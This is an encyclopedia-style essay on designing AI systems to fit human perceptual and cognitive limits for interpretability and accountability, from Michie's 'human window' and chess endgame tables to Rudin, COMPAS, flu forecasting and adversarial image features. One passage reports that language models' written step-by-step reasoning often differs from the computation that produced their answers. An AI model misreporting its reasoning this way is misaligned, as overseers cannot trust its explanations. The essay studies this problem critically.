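# Human perceptual and social limits as design requirements for AI systems

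## The idea of building machines to fit human limits

People can see and hear only some signals, keep only a few ideas in mind at once, read at a limited speed, and judge a machine's behaviour by habits they formed with other people. These are human limits, or measurable bounds on what people can perceive, remember, work out, attend to or infer about others. Since the 1970s, some artificial intelligence researchers have argued that designers should build machines to stay within such limits for the sake of interpretability and accountability. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system reaches its outputs. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision and bear its consequences. It depends partly on interpretability, since a supervisor who cannot follow a system will have trouble explaining what it did.

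### Thompson's chess table

Donald Michie, a machine-intelligence researcher at Edinburgh, built much of his case for fitting machines to human limits on a chess program. According to Michie and Johnston's *The Creative Computer* (1984), Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented the program at a computing congress in Toronto in 1977. It played a single ending, king and queen against king and rook. Chess players already knew that the side with the queen wins from all but a few positions, but they had no complete set of rules for doing so. Thompson had his computer work backwards through the ending to find a best move for every position, rather than trying to write such rules himself. The computer stored the results in a table of about four million entries. To play, the program looked up the current position and made the move listed for it.

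Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, played the queen's side at the congress. Every position they faced was a win for them, but they tried many times and never won. The defence broke the first rule that players learn about this ending, to keep the rook close to its king, and the two masters kept missing the best reply. They wanted to know the idea behind the moves, but the only explanation available was that the moves were in the table.

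Anyone could have read any entry in Thompson's table, and he could explain how his computer had filled it in. But nobody could get advice from it such as "drive the enemy king to the edge of the board", because its four million pairs of position and move contain no goals, threats or plans. Michie and Johnston compared this with Socrates' complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that written words only repeat themselves when a reader questions them.

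Rubery, in *MARK RUBERY CHESS*, a newspaper column, recalls a later match, in 1978, in which the grandmaster Walter Browne played the same ending against Thompson's program Belle. Browne could not win within fifty moves, the point at which the rules of chess allow a draw, although perfect play would have needed only 31. He prepared better for a rematch and won the rook on the fiftieth move. An expert could therefore learn to cope with the table, so the limit that Berliner and Day ran into was partly a matter of training.

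### From the chessboard to the control room

Michie and Johnston worried that cheap memory would lead engineers to build the same kind of table for factories, air traffic and air defence, listing an action for each situation instead of a move for each chess position. If such a system took an action that looked as wrong as separating the king and rook, its supervisors would have to decide immediately whether it was a fault or a very good choice, and the system could not explain it to them.

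Besides the table, they give four cases from working life. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a small valve stuck, and between 100 and 200 alarms went off within the first few minutes. The operators made the accident worse, which the President's commission attributed to confusion. At the Hoogovens steelworks in the Netherlands, output fell after the company installed a highly automated rolling mill in 1975. The operators could no longer see the steel, did not fully understand the control programs, and sometimes left their posts. American air traffic controllers had serious difficulty telling what was going on in their computerised system, according to a University of Illinois laboratory. Over eight months in 1979 and 1980, the North American air defence centre sent out three false alerts of a Soviet missile attack.

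Michie and Johnston concluded that the decisions of a responsibly designed system must be "not only scrutable but refutable". An officer who reads that twenty missiles are on their way must be able to ask for the system's reasons and reject them.

The cases support this unevenly. Berliner and Day had too few reasons, but the operators at Three Mile Island had a different problem, too many signals. The three missile alerts came from an exercise tape loaded by mistake, a failed chip, and an apparently deliberate attempt to reproduce the chip failure. Human checking worked in these cases, since staff cancelled each alert within minutes. Hoogovens matches the chess story best, and a detail in van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* makes the match closer. At first the operators were tempted to step in even though the automatic control was running as accurately as its designers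 had intended. Once they had learned to stand back, they failed to step in when they needed to.

Michie and Johnston also forecast that the computers of the 1990s would become unusable unless designers changed course, but the computers remained usable. They had already accepted part of the explanation, that opacity does little harm in simple tasks. They insisted on comprehensible machines only where a problem is so hard that people and machines must work on it together, or where lives or the running of the economy depend on the result.

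### The human window

Thompson could instead have written a short program that holds only the rules of chess and finds each move by trying the possible continuations through to the end of the game. The full reasons for a move would then be a tree with perhaps a hundred million branching points, which nobody could read either. A person gets too little explanation from the table and far too much from the search. Between them is a narrow range, which Michie called the human window, where a program needs about as much memory and calculation as a person can manage.

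Van Emden and Vellino break the idea into two tests, whether people can understand a program and whether they can carry it out. Anyone could carry out the table by looking up moves as in a telephone directory, but they would have no idea why a given move was right. The searching program is easy to understand and check, but a person carrying it out would get lost after a few layers of move and countermove, because working memory can hold only a little of what someone is thinking about at the moment. A program lies in the window if it passes both tests. For queen against rook, they describe two candidates. One groups positions into classes that a player can recognise and attaches a move to each class. The other divides the ending into a series of smaller goals, each close enough to keep the search for it short. Too many goals would put the program outside the window, since nobody could keep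 track of them.

Some tasks may have no window. According to van Emden and Vellino, Michie thought the job of machine intelligence was to find out whether each task has one and, if so, to build the program inside it. Cost no longer pushes designers towards the window, if it ever did. Van Emden and Vellino argue that in an idealised market, where a buyer pays for every bit of speed and memory, the cheapest program for this ending would lie near the readable ones. But they also point out that even the cheapest real computer can now hold the whole table. Designers who want a program inside the window therefore have to make that a requirement. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) added intelligibility to the aims of machine learning, alongside accuracy, quantity, cost and speed. Later researchers developed measured and formal versions of the window.

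### The Human-Like Computing programme

The idea came back in Britain in 2016 as a funding priority. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) held a workshop on "human-like computing" in Bristol that February and paid for another at Cumberland Lodge in October, the twentieth meeting in the Machine Intelligence series, whose tenth volume Michie had co-edited. The EPSRC Human-Like Computing Network+ followed, with a budget of £1.64 million over five years. Imperial College London dates it from 2018 to 2023. Muggleton and Chater (2022), who edited the programme's book, put the network's membership at around sixty British groups in artificial intelligence and cognitive science.

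The network's aims partly overlapped with Michie's. It set out to give machines human-like abilities in perception, reasoning and learning so that they could work and communicate with people. Muggleton and Chater list among its main questions how AI systems might explain their decisions, converse in natural language, learn from a few examples and learn with little supervision. Learning from a few examples would make a machine more capable even if no one understood it any better. The Software Sustainability Institute, writing while the field was still new, described a hope closer to the human window, that machines might come to share the representations people use and that people could then make sense of a machine's account of its reasoning.

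In July 2023 the Royal Society published a journal issue on "cognitive artificial intelligence", based on a meeting that the network had proposed. Bundy, Chater and Muggleton (2023), in *Introduction to ‘Cognitive artificial intelligence’*, listed transparent decisions and accountability among the public's concerns about AI. They also wrote, 46 years after Toronto, that the field still needed "new experimental work in psychology" on the "cognitive and social constraints" of people who deal with machines. They did not name a specific constraint or give a value for one.

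### What a requirement can restrict

A requirement that a machine fit human limits can apply to its inputs, its computation, or its outputs and actions. Michie and Johnston give an example of each, though they do not sort them this way.

For a system's inputs, they asked how robots working together in a factory should signal to one another. Radio or infra-red would work, but they preferred synthesised speech, which work at Edinburgh had shown to be feasible, because a human supervisor could then listen in. A rule based on this preference would let each robot take from the others only signals above a human perceptual threshold, which is the strength at which people detect a signal, or tell two signals apart, on a stated proportion of trials. The definition includes a proportion because people hear the same faint sound on some trials and miss it on others.

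Replacing Thompson's table with rules about classes of position restricts how the program computes a move, but its input and output stay the same. The program may play a little worse, which Michie and Johnston openly accepted. They argued that designers must give up some performance for transparency, and that they can do so because the cost of machines keeps falling while the cost of people does not.

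The displays at Hoogovens showed the state of the process. Among other changes, consultants from the British Steel Corporation asked for displays that would help operators understand the automation's decisions, which could be done without changing how the controller computed them.

Michie and Johnston thought that restricting a program's output was not enough, at least in a complex field. They argued that if the program's inner workings correspond to nothing in human thinking, adding a friendly explanatory layer is like giving someone in Dover a powerful telescope to see the Eiffel Tower, when the curve of the earth blocks the view however good the lens. Dix (2016), in *Human-Like Computing and Human–Computer Interaction*, a personal report on an EPSRC workshop, was more lenient. He would accept an opaque learning process as long as it produced something readable, and he compared this with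 a judge who may have a gut feeling about a defendant but has to set out a reasoned judgment. His own system, Query-by-Browsing, worked out from examples what a user was looking for and then wrote the result as a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. This example supports his position well, because a person can read the query, run it and see whether it fetches the right records. The comparison with a judge is weaker, because a well-reasoned judgment does not prove that the judge decided for those reasons.

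### Sharing human limits and respecting them

A machine can respect human limits without having them itself. It can have any amount of memory and speed, so long as it stays within those limits when it deals with people. Dix asked whether designers should copy human failings, and his answer depended on their purpose. Researchers who want to understand the mind probably should. Engineers who only want a better algorithm can combine the best parts of human and machine. A program that deals with people should show some human limits, even if they are "put on", because a chess program that always wins is not much fun to play.

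Michie and Johnston leaned towards having machines share human limits, and wrote that designers must build computers "in the image of the human mind". They also stated the opposing view, that a world chess champion's inability to hold a million positions in his head is his bad luck, and a programmer has no reason to copy the defect.

A machine could respect human limits without sharing them. A chess program could keep the whole of Thompson's table and still advise a player to take a slightly longer win that passes through stages a person can name. Endgame manuals already include some lines chosen this way. But some of the best moves, such as separating the king and rook, have no short explanation. The program must then offer either a worse move with a reason or the best move without one. The worse option is acceptable in chess, but perhaps not in air defence.

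A robot can resemble a person outwardly, with a friendly face for example, without sharing human limits or respecting them. Gweon, Fan and Kim, in one of the papers that Bundy and colleagues introduce, want machines to model the minds of the people they deal with, and regard copying human expressions, gestures and speech patterns as superficial by comparison.

Michie and Johnston expected that societies would eventually enforce comprehensibility much as they enforce limits on car noise and fumes, and would refuse to certify a system that many people depend on if its strategies were impenetrably complex. European lawmakers have since made human oversight a legal duty. A noise limit works because an inspector can measure the noise. A design specification likewise needs a quantity, a permitted value, the people it must hold for, and a test. "Operators must be able to follow the alarms" is too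 vague to be a specification. It would have to state how many alarms may sound in a minute, which operators must still be able to find the fault, and what simulator trial would test whether they can. Browne's two games suggest why a specification must name the people, since the same grandmaster failed at first and succeeded after some study. The permitted value is harder to determine. Three Mile Island is fair evidence that a hundred alarms in a few minutes are too many for a trained crew, but it doesn't show whether twenty would have been.

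## The argument from interpretability and the objections to it

Michie and Johnston's case for comprehensible machines comes down to a short argument, which later writers have repeated with newer examples:

1. People must understand a system in order to check it.
2. Human understanding has a limited capacity.
3. Anyone explaining a system that exceeds this capacity has to simplify it, and the simplification may mislead.
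4. Designers should therefore build systems that need checking within that capacity.

The conclusion does not follow without the further assumption that the benefit of checking outweighs whatever is lost through the restriction. Most critics of the argument dispute that assumption, but the premises also need some revision.

### Whether checking requires understanding

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, take these examples from writers who see little harm in opaque medical software. Researchers can check such a treatment by counting how many patients it helps. Thompson's chess table would pass a similar test, since anyone could play it against strong opponents and see that it always wins from a winning position.

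Counting outcomes shows how well a system does on average, but Michie and Johnston's officer, who reads that twenty missiles are on their way, has to judge one report before anyone knows the outcome. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a similar difficulty in American courts. Judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether the police will arrest a defendant again after release. The score does not account for how serious the current charge is, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many of them do not know this. A judge who assumes that the score already covers the charge will leave it out, and the program's overall accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

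The premise that checking a system requires understanding it is too broad. People can check some outputs directly, like the database queries that Dix's system wrote, and they can check a long record by counting the errors. They need to understand the system when they must accept or reject a single decision before its outcome is known, especially when they have relevant information that the system lacks. This is the case in bail, air defence and much of medicine, but not in a lot of ordinary software.

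### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known modern version of the argument. She objects to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces to account for a model's output afterwards. She wants designers instead to restrict the model's form in advance, for example by allowing it only a few variables, so that people can understand the model itself.

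She justifies using few variables by saying that people can handle at most 7±2 "cognitive entities" at once. This is weak support for a design rule, because she does not say what counts as an entity and accepts that a short list of variables helps in some fields but not in others. Experiments on how large an explanation people can follow are a better guide to this limit.

She argues on logical grounds that explanations must simplify. An explanation that matched everything a model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Every explanation of a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

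The proof covers explanations of a whole model, but a single decision can be easier to explain. A program with ten thousand rules may refuse a loan because of one of them, and quoting that rule gives a short and completely accurate explanation. Deep neural networks seldom allow this, because so many of their parts contribute to each output.

Rudin's more damaging point is that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it quite possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the explanation "your score is high because you are black" might predict scores correctly but misreport how COMPAS calculated them. She finds a similar fault in saliency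 maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. In her example, the map of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence that it shows a flute.

Even a faithful highlight may not help much. Hatherley and colleagues imagine a doctor who disagrees with a program that has classed a patient as high risk based on a breast scan. The highlight shows the doctor which features of the scan raised the score, but gives no reason to think those features should have raised it.

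Against COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries for each defendant, Rudin sets a model of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes. She reports that the two are equally accurate. The small model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, she points out, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. (With 130 independent entries the figure comes to about 73%.)

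Gigerenzer (2023), in *Psychological AI*, describes a rule that a judge could apply without a computer to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Defendants under 21 get 3 points for age, those from 21 to 30 get 2, and those from 31 to 50 get 1. One earlier failure to appear adds 2 points, and two or more add 3. The court releases anyone who scores below 3.5 and asks the rest for bail. Gigerenzer reports that, in tests on 165,000 court cases, the rule performed better than the judges and as well as complex models that used all 64 recorded features.

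A reader can work out in a minute or two what the rule does. It never requires bail from people who have not missed a court date, because age alone adds at most 3 points. It also releases everyone over 50, however many dates they have missed. A judge may find that second result absurd and overrule it, which is what Michie and Johnston meant when they asked for decisions that people can refute. A judge would have little chance of finding such a result in a secret formula with 130 inputs.

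### Griffiths on human limits

Griffiths (2020), a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, offers a reason why capable machines tend to be hard to follow. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* argues that human intelligence has the character it does because people have limited time, computation and communication.

A person has less than a million hours of experience to learn from, so must learn from few examples. This requires strong inductive biases, Griffiths's term for everything apart from the data that influences what a learner concludes. Machines can rely on data instead. The language model GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about as many words as a person would say in more than 5,000 years of nonstop talking.

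People also have to make do with one brain, which cannot be enlarged when a problem is hard. They cope by dividing problems into parts. Griffiths describes this with a formula from artificial intelligence research, in which a thinker with limited resources chooses the computation $c$ that maximises

$$\max_a E_{p_c(x|a)}[u(x)] - \text{cost}(c)$$

The first term is the expected value of the best action $a$, according to the computation's estimates. The second is the amount of resources the computation uses. When thinking uses a lot of resources, it is better to plan only as far as a nearby subgoal. A machine that can think using almost no resources can plan all the way to the end and doesn't need subgoals.

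Griffiths illustrates the difference with the Rubik's cube. Researchers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, never more than 20 moves, but these solutions sit in a huge lookup table with little structure, like Thompson's chess table. The fastest human methods take around 50 moves, but they go through stages such as completing one side, and they fit in a short booklet. People explain a plan mostly by describing its subgoals, so when a machine plans without subgoals, there is very little for an explainer to describe.

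Human communication is limited because people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, as engineers can with what a machine has learned. People rely instead on language, teaching and institutions. Sharing knowledge in these ways also qualifies the premise about limited capacity, because scientists jointly understand far more than any one of them does. A team of inspectors might likewise check a system that none of them could follow alone, but each would have to trust the others, which would make it harder to say who is responsible for the result.

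Griffiths argues that machines need to be like people when they face the same limits. A program that adapts to a new user has to learn from little data, because the user may give up on it. Designers of systems that must decide quickly may also have something to learn from people, and systems with poor links to one another may need something like a language. Few machines face all of these limits together, but Griffiths suggests that a space probe might, because it has to act on its own with little power and a slow connection to Earth.

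His reasoning extends to human supervision, although it is not on his list. A supervised machine is subject to the communication limit because nobody can copy its state into the supervisor's head, so on his account it needs a good way to teach or inform the supervisor. This supports limits on what passes between machine and supervisor. It gives much weaker support to limits on how the machine computes, because a machine may be able to describe a result clearly even if it used a method that no person could.

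### Machines that reason like their users

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call for methods for building AI that reasons as its user would with enough time and information, and that reports this reasoning truthfully. A readable model can fall short of this. Many researchers model people's moral choices as a weighted sum of the relevant factors, which is easy to read. But when interviewers asked people how they decided, many described rules with cut-off points.

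They support the proposal with a survey in which 150 people in the United States read about three imaginary systems. The first could not report how it reached its output. The second reported its reasoning accurately, but the reasoning was foreign to human ways of thinking. The third also reported its reasoning accurately, and its designers had modelled that reasoning on that of "a thoughtful, informed person". If all three were equally accurate, 86.6% of participants could imagine preferring the third in some situation. A statistically significant majority preferred it in 5 of 16 areas, including bail, military targeting and the allocation of medical resources. Participants cared much less about which system forecast the weather.

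The survey has some weaknesses as evidence. Its wording favoured the third system, because "thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments and "foreign" is not. It assumed that the systems were equally accurate, so participants did not have to weigh accuracy against other qualities, which is the choice that matters most in practice. Participants' preferences also do not show that they could have checked the system they chose. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether familiar reasoning makes an AI's explanations easier to understand.

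Keswani and colleagues also answer four objections. The first is that neural networks already work like brains, so there is nothing left to align. They reply that even the best networks, whatever they share with neurons, operate at a different level of abstraction from human reasoning. The second is that trust should depend on performance alone. They agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria and that many uses do not require human-like reasoning, but maintain that some important uses do. The third is that human-like reasoning would reduce accuracy too much. Following Rudin, they reply that no principle makes this loss inevitable. The last is that modelling one person's reasoning would take too much data. They suggest starting with narrow tasks and asking users for their reasons, which should take fewer examples than inferring everything from choices.

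A machine that reasons exactly like its user will tend to repeat the user's mistakes, and the user is less likely to notice them because the reasoning looks familiar. Making a system reason this way can also lose the benefit of unfamiliar reasoning, which can catch errors that people miss. The paper mentions this problem early on but does not fully deal with it.

### The price in accuracy

Whether readable models are less accurate is partly a mathematical question, and Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, sets it out clearly. Suppose a designer can choose from many models, and write $L(h)$ for the error that model $h$ makes on the available data. If $h^*$ is the model with the smallest error, another model counts as accurate when it does almost as well:

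$$L(h) - L(h^*) \leq \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small margin that the designer picks. Call the set of accurate models $\mathcal{H}_A$.

Requiring a model to be readable restricts the designer to a smaller set of models, $\mathcal{H}_C$. The best model in this set cannot have a lower error on these data than the best model overall, so the requirement can never reduce that error. But it raises the error by more than $\epsilon$ only if $\mathcal{H}_A \cap \mathcal{H}_C = \emptyset$, where $\mathcal{H}_A$ is the set of models whose error is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and some of them may be readable.

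Rudin calls the general trade-off a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped her team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm would have. This is consistent with Fazelpour's inequality, which compares models only on the same data.

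Rudin's claim does not cover every field. The review *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* holds that many real problems cannot be solved with any model that people can read directly. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought large gains in image recognition, though she thinks designers can make them partly readable without losing those gains.

The dispute is sharpest in medicine. The ethicist Alex John London, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, argued in 2019 that using a less accurate model puts patients at risk. Without assurance of a compensating benefit, he wrote, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". He argued that patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor knows why it works.

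Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate program helps nobody if doctors ignore it. Experts are especially likely to reject advice from a program that seems opaque to them, even after seeing it do well. Hatherley and colleagues also point out that a better diagnosis does not automatically make a patient healthier, and that as of January 2023 there was little evidence that even the most accurate systems had improved patients' health.

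The second point is stronger. If doctors avoid opaque programs only out of habit, a hospital could try to change the habit and keep the better program. Readability also does not always increase trust. Fazelpour cites an experiment in which people lost trust in a prediction when they saw that it came from a simple decision tree. But he supports Hatherley and colleagues on the general issue, because what matters is how well the doctor and program perform together, and a slightly less accurate program can improve their joint performance if the doctor knows when to overrule it. London asked for concrete assurance of a benefit, which would require a trial in which patients do better with the readable but less accurate program. Hatherley and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they do not describe a trial in which it did.

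In one case, flu forecasting, the simpler method was clearly more accurate. Google's engineers looked through 50 million search queries for ones that rose and fell with doctor visits for flu, and combined 45 variables in a program called Google Flu Trends. In 2009 swine flu arrived in spring, outside the usual season, and the program underestimated it for months. The engineers raised the number of variables to about 160, but the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than half. Google closed the service in 2015.

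Gigerenzer and three colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses a single number, the share of doctor visits due to flu in the most recent week with data. The rule predicts that this week's share will be the same. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by 9% on average and Google Flu Trends by 20%. The rule did better in every year. Gigerenzer took the idea from recency, people's tendency to give most weight to what happened last. Psychologists often treat this tendency as an error, but he thinks it makes sense when conditions can change without warning.

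The rule always lags behind the epidemic, so it can never warn that one is about to start. It needs a recent count, and American health authorities publish theirs one to two weeks late. Google Flu Trends was also a weak model to compare it with. In a later comparison with better-designed models, none was more accurate than the rule at predicting one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network was more accurate at three or four.

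According to Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, complex algorithms do best where the rules are fixed and data are plentiful, but simple ones can match or beat them where the world keeps changing. This is a problem for Michie's argument, because his favourite example was chess, a game with fixed rules, where requiring programs to be readable should reduce their performance most. In bail decisions and flu prediction, where conditions change, limiting complexity may not reduce accuracy at all.

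### Whether AI should resemble people

Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, object to building human-like AI at all, mainly on moral grounds. They argue that a machine with a human psychology could suffer and would probably fear death. Building one out of curiosity would impose those risks on it, and building one to do our work would amount to making a slave. They also doubt that human intelligence is worth copying, because people have failed for generations to solve problems such as living in peace, and because there are already plenty of people.

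They would rather have machines that make up for human weaknesses. They think a machine could counteract people's habit of ignoring evidence against their beliefs, for example, but only to the extent that it did not share the habit. They also mention AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It represents proteins in many more dimensions than people use, which lets it detect patterns that people cannot see but also makes it hard to explain.

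The moral objection applies to machines that share human psychology, and a bail rule with two variables has no psychology. The objection counts against Michie and Johnston's wish to build computers in the image of the human mind, but not against limiting a machine's reports to what a supervisor can follow. AlphaFold is a more serious problem for the argument from interpretability, because a version restricted to human representations might lose the patterns that make it useful. But biologists can compare a predicted protein shape with a measured one, so this is one of the cases where people can check an output without understanding the program.

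Dietrich and colleagues are closer to the argument than their title suggests. They want AI systems to work in teams with people, and they say that in law, engineering and science such a system must be able to explain what it is doing and why. It would also need a working model of its teammates' cognitive strengths and weaknesses. A designer would have to know the human limits to build that model.

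### Teaching people what the machine knows

Researchers could try to extend people's abilities instead of restricting machines. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

The researchers first looked for concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, and searched for the sparsest vector $v$ (the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, $\|v\|_1$) that met certain constraints. For a plan, the constraints came from sequences of moves. They then kept only the concepts that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They also discarded any concept that another AI system, with no prior knowledge of it, failed to learn and use in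 tests.

They made chess puzzles from the remaining concepts and gave them to four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions. The players tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and then tried again. All four found more of the moves that AlphaZero would have chosen. In one example, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook on the king's side, where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup on the other side of the board. The players' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated such plans.

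This is good evidence that the limits of human understanding are not fixed, and it is consistent with Browne doing better against Thompson's program after he had prepared. But AI systems still need to be designed around human limits. Four of the best chess players in the world are a small and very unusual sample, and their gains are weak evidence of what a nurse or a control-room operator could learn. Schut and colleagues also chose concepts that were teachable, so the study cannot show how much of what AlphaZero learned is unteachable. And the players learned from examples, without having the concepts explained in words, which may be enough for playing better chess. But a supervisor who has learned to expect a machine's choices won't necessarily be able to tell when one is wrong, and may even have become less inclined to check.

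Training seems to give a person more ideas to draw on, but nothing in the study suggests that it lets them hold more ideas in mind at once.

### Letting an AI assistant explain

The newest alternative to built-in limits is to allow a machine of any complexity and have an AI assistant explain it. This has an advantage over the explanations that Rudin criticised. A person can ask the assistant what it meant, request a simpler version, or raise an objection and get an answer, none of which was possible with Thompson's table.

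But the person then has to trust that the explanation describes what the system really did, and that whatever the assistant left out did not matter. There is reason to doubt the first even when a model explains itself. Keswani and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Barez and others that the step-by-step reasoning language models write out often differs from the computation that produced the answer. They argue that training a model to follow written principles does not solve the problem, because nobody can reliably verify that a principle the model mentions influenced its decision. A separate assistant may have been trained on much the same material as the system it explains, and could share its blind spots. If the explanation is wrong, an engineer has two opaque systems to repair, a complaint Rudin made about post-hoc explanation in 2018.

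People can test some of these explanations without understanding either system. Suppose an assistant says that a defendant's risk score is high because of his age. If the vendor allows it, his lawyer can change only the age and see whether the score falls. This is a better test than checking whether the explanation predicts past scores, because a wrong explanation can also predict them, as the dispute over ProPublica's model showed.

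The method only works for changes that someone thinks of trying. COMPAS has over 130 entries, which make more than 8,000 pairs, so the lawyer would need another program to try changing each pair. But that program could be short enough for the lawyer's own expert to read, even if COMPAS and the assistant are not.

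## Signals that machines use and people cannot perceive

A lawyer testing a COMPAS score can read every entry he changes. But many AI systems work from photographs, scans or recordings, and their outputs can depend on differences in the input that nobody would notice or think to test. Designers could try to avoid this by building systems that respond only to what people can perceive, but they would first need to know the limits of human perception.

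### How psychologists measure a threshold

Suppose a researcher shows a radiologist pairs of small X-ray patches. One patch in each pair contains a faint spot, and the radiologist has to say which. The researcher varies the contrast of the spot and records how often she is right at each level. Psychologists call the resulting curve the psychometric function. It gives the probability of a correct answer for a signal of strength $x$:

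$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\left(1 - e^{-(x/\alpha)^{\beta}}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the guessing rate, or how often someone who saw nothing would be right by luck. The lapse rate, $\lambda$, is how often people get even an obvious case wrong, perhaps because they blinked or pressed the wrong key. The last bracket rises from 0 to 1 as the signal gets stronger. In it, $\alpha$ sets how strong a signal the person needs, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. (This bracket is the Weibull function, one of several shapes in common use.)

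With two patches to choose from, $\gamma$ is 0.5. If $\lambda$ is 0.02, $\alpha$ is a contrast of 2%, and $\beta$ is 2, the bracket comes to 0.22 at 1% contrast, so the radiologist is right 61% of the time (0.5 + 0.48 × 0.22 = 0.61). Her accuracy rises to 80% at 2% contrast and 97% at 4%, but it never exceeds 98% because of lapses.

The observer's contrast threshold depends on the rate of correct answers that the researcher chooses. It is 1.7% for 75% correct and 2.7% for 90% correct, although her eyes have not changed.

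Her perception also extends below the threshold. At 0.5% contrast she would still be right 53% of the time, though she would probably say she was guessing. The researcher would need about 1,200 trials to tell this apart from luck. A program trained on hundreds of thousands of images has far more examples than that, and it can combine many faint signals at once.

### Unnoticed patterns in photographs

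Computer scientists encountered this problem through adversarial perturbations, small changes that an attacker makes to an input so that a model gives the wrong answer. For an image, the attacker works out how the model's answer depends on each pixel, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* gives the example of a slightly altered photograph of an orange that a model labels "power drill". Some perturbations are too small for an ordinary screen to display.

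Many researchers regarded these errors as flaws in the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the networks are picking up patterns that really do predict the right answer. They define a feature as any function $f$ that gives an image $x$ a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

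$$E[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho, \quad \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$ of small ones:

$$E\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma, \quad \gamma > 0$$

(This $\gamma$ is unrelated to guessing rates.) A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful and non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network only for usefulness, so if a faint pattern across the whole picture predicts "cat" as well as a pair of ears does, training does not favor the ears.

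To find out whether such patterns exist, the researchers chose a different class for each image in a training set, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They altered the picture's pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified it as "cat", then changed its label to "cat". Anyone looking through the new set would see thousands of wrongly labelled pictures. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

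The fresh network was right 63.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Guessing would score 10%, and a network with normal training scored 95.3%. If perturbations were meaningless glitches, the fresh network should have learned nothing. In a harsher experiment, every dog was labeled a cat, every cat was labeled as some other fixed class, and so on. Everything a person could see in those training pictures pointed to the wrong answer, yet the network still scored 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the network scored 87.9% in the first experiment and 64.4% in the harsher one.

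The result is hard to explain unless the patterns people don't notice carry real information about what is in the picture. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples arise in other ways, but they conclude that while a model relies on such patterns, no explanation of it can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. This conclusion strengthens Rudin's case against post-hoc explanation.

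They also did the reverse, building a training set that contained mainly the features an attack-resistant network used. A new network trained on this set in the ordinary way resisted attacks fairly well. This method builds in something like a human limit, but *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that networks without the non-robust features became less accurate on natural images.

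Whether a feature counts as "non-robust" depends on which changes an attacker may make to the image. Researchers usually limit those changes by a distance between pixel values, so a non-robust feature is not necessarily imperceptible. The experiment did not measure a psychometric function. Some non-robust features may also be closer to human vision than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many respond to small patterns that seem meaningless alone but usually occur with patterns people recognise. Others are artefacts of the particular dataset. A designer would want to remove the artefacts, but removing the other non-robust features could make the network worse at detecting features that people also use.

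### Race in X-rays

An unnoticed pattern could do much more harm in medical images than in pictures of cats. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. They used three main collections, which held about 680,000 chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients in the United States. They also used CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks.

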